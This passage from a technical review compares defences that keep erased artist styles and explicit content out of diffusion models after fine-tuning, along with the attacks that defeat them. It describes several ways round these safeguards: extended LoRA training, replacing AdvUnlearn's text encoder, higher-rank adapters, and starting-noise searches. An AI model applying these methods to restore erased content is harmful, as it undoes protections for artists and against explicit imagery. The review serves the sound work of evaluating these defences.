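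The measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4 cover only explicit content, where hardening slowed relearning but did not stop it. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, 26% of images from the hardened ESD-u model showed the erased content, compared with 35% without hardening. If styles behave the same way, the good results on SDXL may only mean that 100 steps were too few to relearn them.

Before any fine-tuning, hardening slightly worsened image quality on everyday captions, raising FID from 16.0 to 17.0 after ESD-u and from 17.6 to 19.2 after UCE. Fine-tuning a hardened model for 100 steps on dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees didn't damage it, but those subjects are an easy case because they are far from the erased content. An illustrator who trains a hardened model on their own Impressionist landscapes may produce gradients very similar to those of a Monet imitator, and could trigger the breakdown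 by accident. Aladawi and colleagues also object that the self-destruction cannot distinguish malicious training from legitimate training.

The breakdown may also be temporary. In one of the tests on explicit content, the model lost a related harmless concept after a single step of fine-tuning, then began to recover it within 12 steps, though the pictures were still poor. Someone trying to relearn a style could probably keep training until the model recovers, or repair the damage by adding ordinary pictures to the training set.

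ResAlign, from *Towards Resilient Safety-Driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), is another attempt to make erasure survive fine-tuning. It targets unsafe content, so it is at best indirect evidence about painters' styles.

### Putting the erasure out of reach of related pictures

Aladawi and colleagues harden a model without simulating an imitator. Their method, projected gradient unlearning, starts with a list of retained concepts that look like the target. It runs prompts for these through the erased model and records the inputs $r$ that reach each layer. For each layer, it finds the few directions that account for a chosen share $\gamma$ of the variation in those inputs, and builds the matrix $P$ that projects onto them. The model then trains for another 100 steps on ESD's loss, with one change to every update:

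$$\nabla_W L \;\leftarrow\; \nabla_W L - (\nabla_W L)\,P$$

The projection removes the part of the update that would affect the retained concepts. The researchers describe the method as blocking the gradients that would later restore the style. But the developer applies the projection only while hardening the model, so later fine-tuning runs without it.

A better explanation is that the method changes the direction of the erasing update. In the earlier two-number example, the matrix is $(1, 0.5)$, Van Gogh is $(1, 0)$ and Monet is $(0.6, 0.8)$. An update that leaves Monet's output alone can only move the matrix along $(0.8, -0.6)$, so erasing Van Gogh completely gives $(0, 1.25)$. Monet's output is still 1, so training on Monet's paintings has no error to correct and leaves Van Gogh's output at 0. Without this protection, the same training raised Van Gogh's output from 0.09 to 0.42.

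Training on Van Gogh's own paintings, however, changes the matrix along $(1, 0)$ and brings his output back to 1 as easily as in an unhardened model. The method should therefore work against revival but do little against relearning. As a side effect, the output for the third painter, at $(0, 1)$, rises from 0.5 to 1.25 in this example.

Aladawi and colleagues tested revival only. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten related concepts in turn after ESD-u, with and without each kind of hardening. The rates are the highest that a classifier found at any stage:

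| | ESD-u alone | With projected gradients | With meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, highest rate | 71.4% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Van Gogh, revival point | 6 | None | 7 |
| Golf ball, highest rate | 75.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Golf ball, revival point | 1 | 4 | None |
| Time to harden | | About 6 minutes | About 2 hours |
| GPU memory | | About 12 GB | Over 40 GB |

The drop from 71.4% to 28.6% is large, and six minutes on a consumer graphics card is little compute. The claim that the style didn't revive is less certain, because the threshold is 30%. If the test used 21 images, as the rates suggest, one more image counted as Van Gogh would have pushed the result over it. The researchers also chose $\gamma$ using the same test. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 or 0.7 the style stayed below the threshold, but at 0.3 or 0.9 it revived after eight concepts. They recommend 0.7 as a default, but a developer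 erasing a different artist wouldn't know in advance which value to use.

For models erased with UCE, the hardening run uses the ordinary training loss on the retained concepts. That loss doesn't involve Van Gogh, so there is no obvious reason for it to strengthen the erasure of his style. The highest rate fell from 24% to 14%, a difference of about two images.

Retaining objects that look like a golf ball, such as a ping-pong ball, a pearl and an egg, delayed its revival until the fourth concept, while retaining other sports balls delayed it only until the second. For a painter, the equivalent would be retaining artists with similar brushwork and colour, whatever their period or movement.

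### Memorising a replacement

Yuan and colleagues blame revival on erasure losses that never settle, so that any later training lets the weights slide back. Their answer, DiMUM, trains the model to draw something else for the target's captions, using only the ordinary training loss. They take captions that ask for Van Gogh and pair them with pictures in another style, Abstractionism. The model trains on these false pairs and on correctly captioned pictures of everything else:

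$$L = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, c)\in D'_u}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{(x, c)\in D_r}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\rVert^2$$

where $D'_u$ holds the false pairs, $D_r$ the pictures to retain, and $\beta$ balances the two. Both parts can reach a minimum at the same time. Kumari and colleagues had tried a very similar loss for Concept Ablation in 2023, but preferred their main method because it converged faster. Speed may have been the wrong criterion, since Concept Ablation's main method later reverted completely under training on other styles.

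DiMUM held up much better in that test. After 2,000 steps of erasure and 10,000 steps of training on the other UnlearnCanvas styles, Van Gogh appeared among the classifier's top three guesses in at most 2% of images, compared with 39% for SalUn and 98% for ESD. With only 1,000 steps of erasure, the figure for DiMUM was 17%. DiMUM also kept producing Abstractionism when prompted for Van Gogh, in at least 59% of images after 2,000 steps of erasure and 91% after 5,000. In the longest run, FID worsened from 40.9 to 48.1, while SalUn's stayed at about 41.

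Yuan and colleagues did not train the hardened model on Van Gogh's pictures, and their argument gives little reason to expect that it would resist relearning his style. The weights are at a minimum of the loss on DiMUM's training set, which does not include real Van Goghs captioned with his name. The loss on those pairs should be high, so LoRA would probably get a strong training signal from the first step. The model has learned to link his name to Abstractionism, and a few paintings can teach it another link.

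### Defences against prompts

AdvUnlearn and STEREO, often described simply as robust, were designed to withstand adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn searches for a prompt that makes the erased model predict the same noise as the base model would for the artist's name, erases that prompt too, and repeats the search. STEREO alternates between a similar search and further erasure. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* reports that erasing the concept of a parachute on V100 GPUs took 53 hours with AdvUnlearn, compared with 3.5 hours with ESD and 2.7 with STEREO.

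AdvUnlearn has nevertheless resisted LoRA relearning of a style best, both in the 100-step test and in MemoRa. However, an imitator could probably bypass it by replacing its text encoder with the public one.

An erased model's resistance to prompts doesn't predict its resistance to relearning with LoRA. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* introduces CeFlune, which finds the few layers that respond most to a concept and retrains only those. The researchers ran five attacks on models with one of six concepts erased, including Van Gogh's style. Of the nine methods tested, CeFlune had the lowest average attack success rate, at 23.7%, compared with 28.1% for STEREO and 30.1% for AdvUnlearn. Yet after 100 steps of LoRA training, CeFlune's erasure of Van Gogh's style was completely undone.

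Work from 2026 continues in the same direction. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that erasing a single word misses the centre of the concept. ESD pushes the model away from the name "Van Gogh", so a prompt that reaches the style by another route still works. AEGIS therefore searches for an embedding whose prediction is close both to the base model's prediction for the name and to the erased model's current one, and uses that embedding in ESD's formula in place of the name. A second term penalises any movement away from the base weights:

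$$L_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

The method applies this penalty only when it conflicts with the erasure, and it needs no images of the concepts it should preserve. In tests by Li and colleagues, the UnlearnDiffAtk prompt attack recovered Van Gogh's style in 12% of cases after AEGIS, 38% after AdvUnlearn and 30% after STEREO.

These figures are hard to reconcile with those in *VisualErase*, which reports 2% for AdvUnlearn and 0% for STEREO under the same attack. Li and colleagues ran every method on the U-Net, which may explain the gap for AdvUnlearn but not for STEREO, which already edits the U-Net. AEGIS also did badly against an attack it hadn't trained for. In the CeFlune paper's tests, searching for a good starting noise instead of a good prompt recovered the concept from AEGIS in 97% of cases, the highest rate among the nine methods.

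No LoRA result is available for AEGIS, and its penalty could make relearning easier. The penalty keeps the weights close to the base model's, which helps preserve other artists' styles but also means a smaller change can restore the erased one. Yuan and colleagues give this closeness as one reason erasure reverses.

### Retraining what the model does with a Van Gogh

*VisualErase* (October 2026) goes further than the prompt-based defences, because it also trains the model without a prompt. The researchers took 100 pictures in Van Gogh's style and used an image editor to make ten realistic versions of each, with the same layout and subject. The model then learns to turn a noisy Van Gogh into its realistic counterpart. If $z^{\text{src}}$ is the latent of the Van Gogh, $z^{\text{ref}}$ that of the counterpart, and $z_t = \alpha_t z^{\text{src}} + \sigma_t \epsilon$ is the noisy version, the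 training target is

$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

Suppose $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\sigma_t = 0.6$. If a single number in the latent is 1.0 for the Van Gogh and 0.4 for the counterpart, and the noise is 0.5, then $z_t = 1.1$ and the target is $(1.1 - 0.32)/0.6 = 1.3$. Removing noise of 1.3 gives $(1.1 - 0.78)/0.8 = 0.4$, the counterpart's value. The model trains towards this target both with the caption and with an empty prompt. A further loss keeps its predictions on the realistic pictures the same as the base model's.

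Training with the empty prompt mattered most. TINA+, which recovers a style from the right starting noise, succeeded in 66% of cases when the model was trained only with captions, and in 2% when it was trained only with the empty prompt. When training used both, plus the retention loss, seven attacks all recovered Van Gogh's style in 0% of cases, and FID rose only from 14.0 to 14.7. Neither result measures whether the model can still produce the styles of Gauguin or Cézanne, and a model that turns anything resembling a Van Gogh into a photograph could well have lost some of these neighboring styles.

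VisualErase is the most interesting of the defences designed against prompt attacks to test with LoRA, since an adapter couldn't restore the style just by reconnecting it to the name. But it was tested only against prompts, learned words and inversion, with the weights fixed. At best, the erased model would be no better at Van Gogh's style than a control model, and LoRA can train a control model to produce it. Relearning might take somewhat longer, because training would first have to stop the model from turning his paintings into photographs.

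| Defence | Main tests on a style | LoRA on pictures of that style |
|---|---|---|
| IMMA | Eight artists erased with ESD | Yes, with 20 pictures for 20 epochs |
| Meta-unlearning | 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on Kinkade or McKernan; training on ten other styles | Not reported |
| Projected gradients | Training on ten other styles | Not reported |
| DiMUM | Training on the other UnlearnCanvas styles | Not reported |
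| AdvUnlearn | Adversarial prompts, inversion | Yes, by other researchers |
| STEREO | Adversarial prompts, inversion | Not reported |
| AEGIS | Adversarial prompts, starting noise | Not reported |
| VisualErase | Adversarial prompts, inversion | Not reported |

### When someone else holds the weights

A developer who publishes a hardened model can't change it again, while the people who download it can keep trying to relearn what was erased. Their simplest option is to train for longer. MemoRa's 500 steps took about 15 minutes, so if a defence made relearning ten times slower, it would take an imitator two and a half hours on one GPU. That would deter a casual user, but not someone who wants to sell the adapter.

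An imitator can also train in ways the defence wasn't designed for. IMMA simulates one LoRA step at a time and protects only cross-attention, so it may not stop a higher-rank adapter trained on every attention layer with 200 varied paintings. Simulating longer training may not solve this. When Gao and colleagues simulated five steps per round instead of one, the model became slightly easier to retrain (on explicit content, 32% of images against 27%).

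Hardening a model protects an artist only if imitators can't switch to an equally good model that hasn't been hardened, and they usually can. If one developer hardens its model against McKernan's style and its competitors don't, her imitators can use a competitor's model.

Hardening is still useful, because many users who fine-tune a model have no interest in the erased artist and would be unhappy to find the style returning in their own product. Projected gradients and DiMUM address this case with fairly good results. A developer could reasonably promise that the style won't come back by accident, provided it has tested this on more than one artist.

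### Private weights and filtered data

Keeping the weights private gives much stronger protection against relearning, because an imitator can then train the model only through whatever service the company running it offers. The company can refuse to train on a named artist, check uploaded pictures with a style-similarity model such as CSD, and withdraw an adapter after a complaint. These controls don't have to withstand an imitator with unlimited attempts on their own computer, so even a simple erasure may be enough on a hosted model. But outside researchers and artists can't inspect the weights, and have to trust the company's account of what it removed.

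Filtering the training data is the other alternative. It avoids the question of hidden remnants but requires training from scratch. Once the weights are public, LoRA can still teach the model a painter's style, as it did with the art-free Blank Canvas Diffusion. Filtering one kind of content also doesn't necessarily make others easier to erase. Li and colleagues found that some methods erased explicit content slightly better from Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered out such images, than from version 1.4. Van Gogh's style, however, was harder to erase from 2.1. After erasure with AEGIS, the UnlearnDiffAtk attack recovered it in 28% of cases on 2.1 and 12% on 1.4, a difference they attributed to the newer model's different text encoder and training data.

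Artists can also protect their pictures with tools such as Glaze and MIST, which add changes too small to see that are meant to disrupt any model's training on the picture. Unlike hardening, this doesn't depend on which model the imitator picks. But artists have to do the work themselves before publishing, so it can't help with paintings that are already online. *IMMA* presents hardening as a way to move that burden from artists to the companies that release the models.
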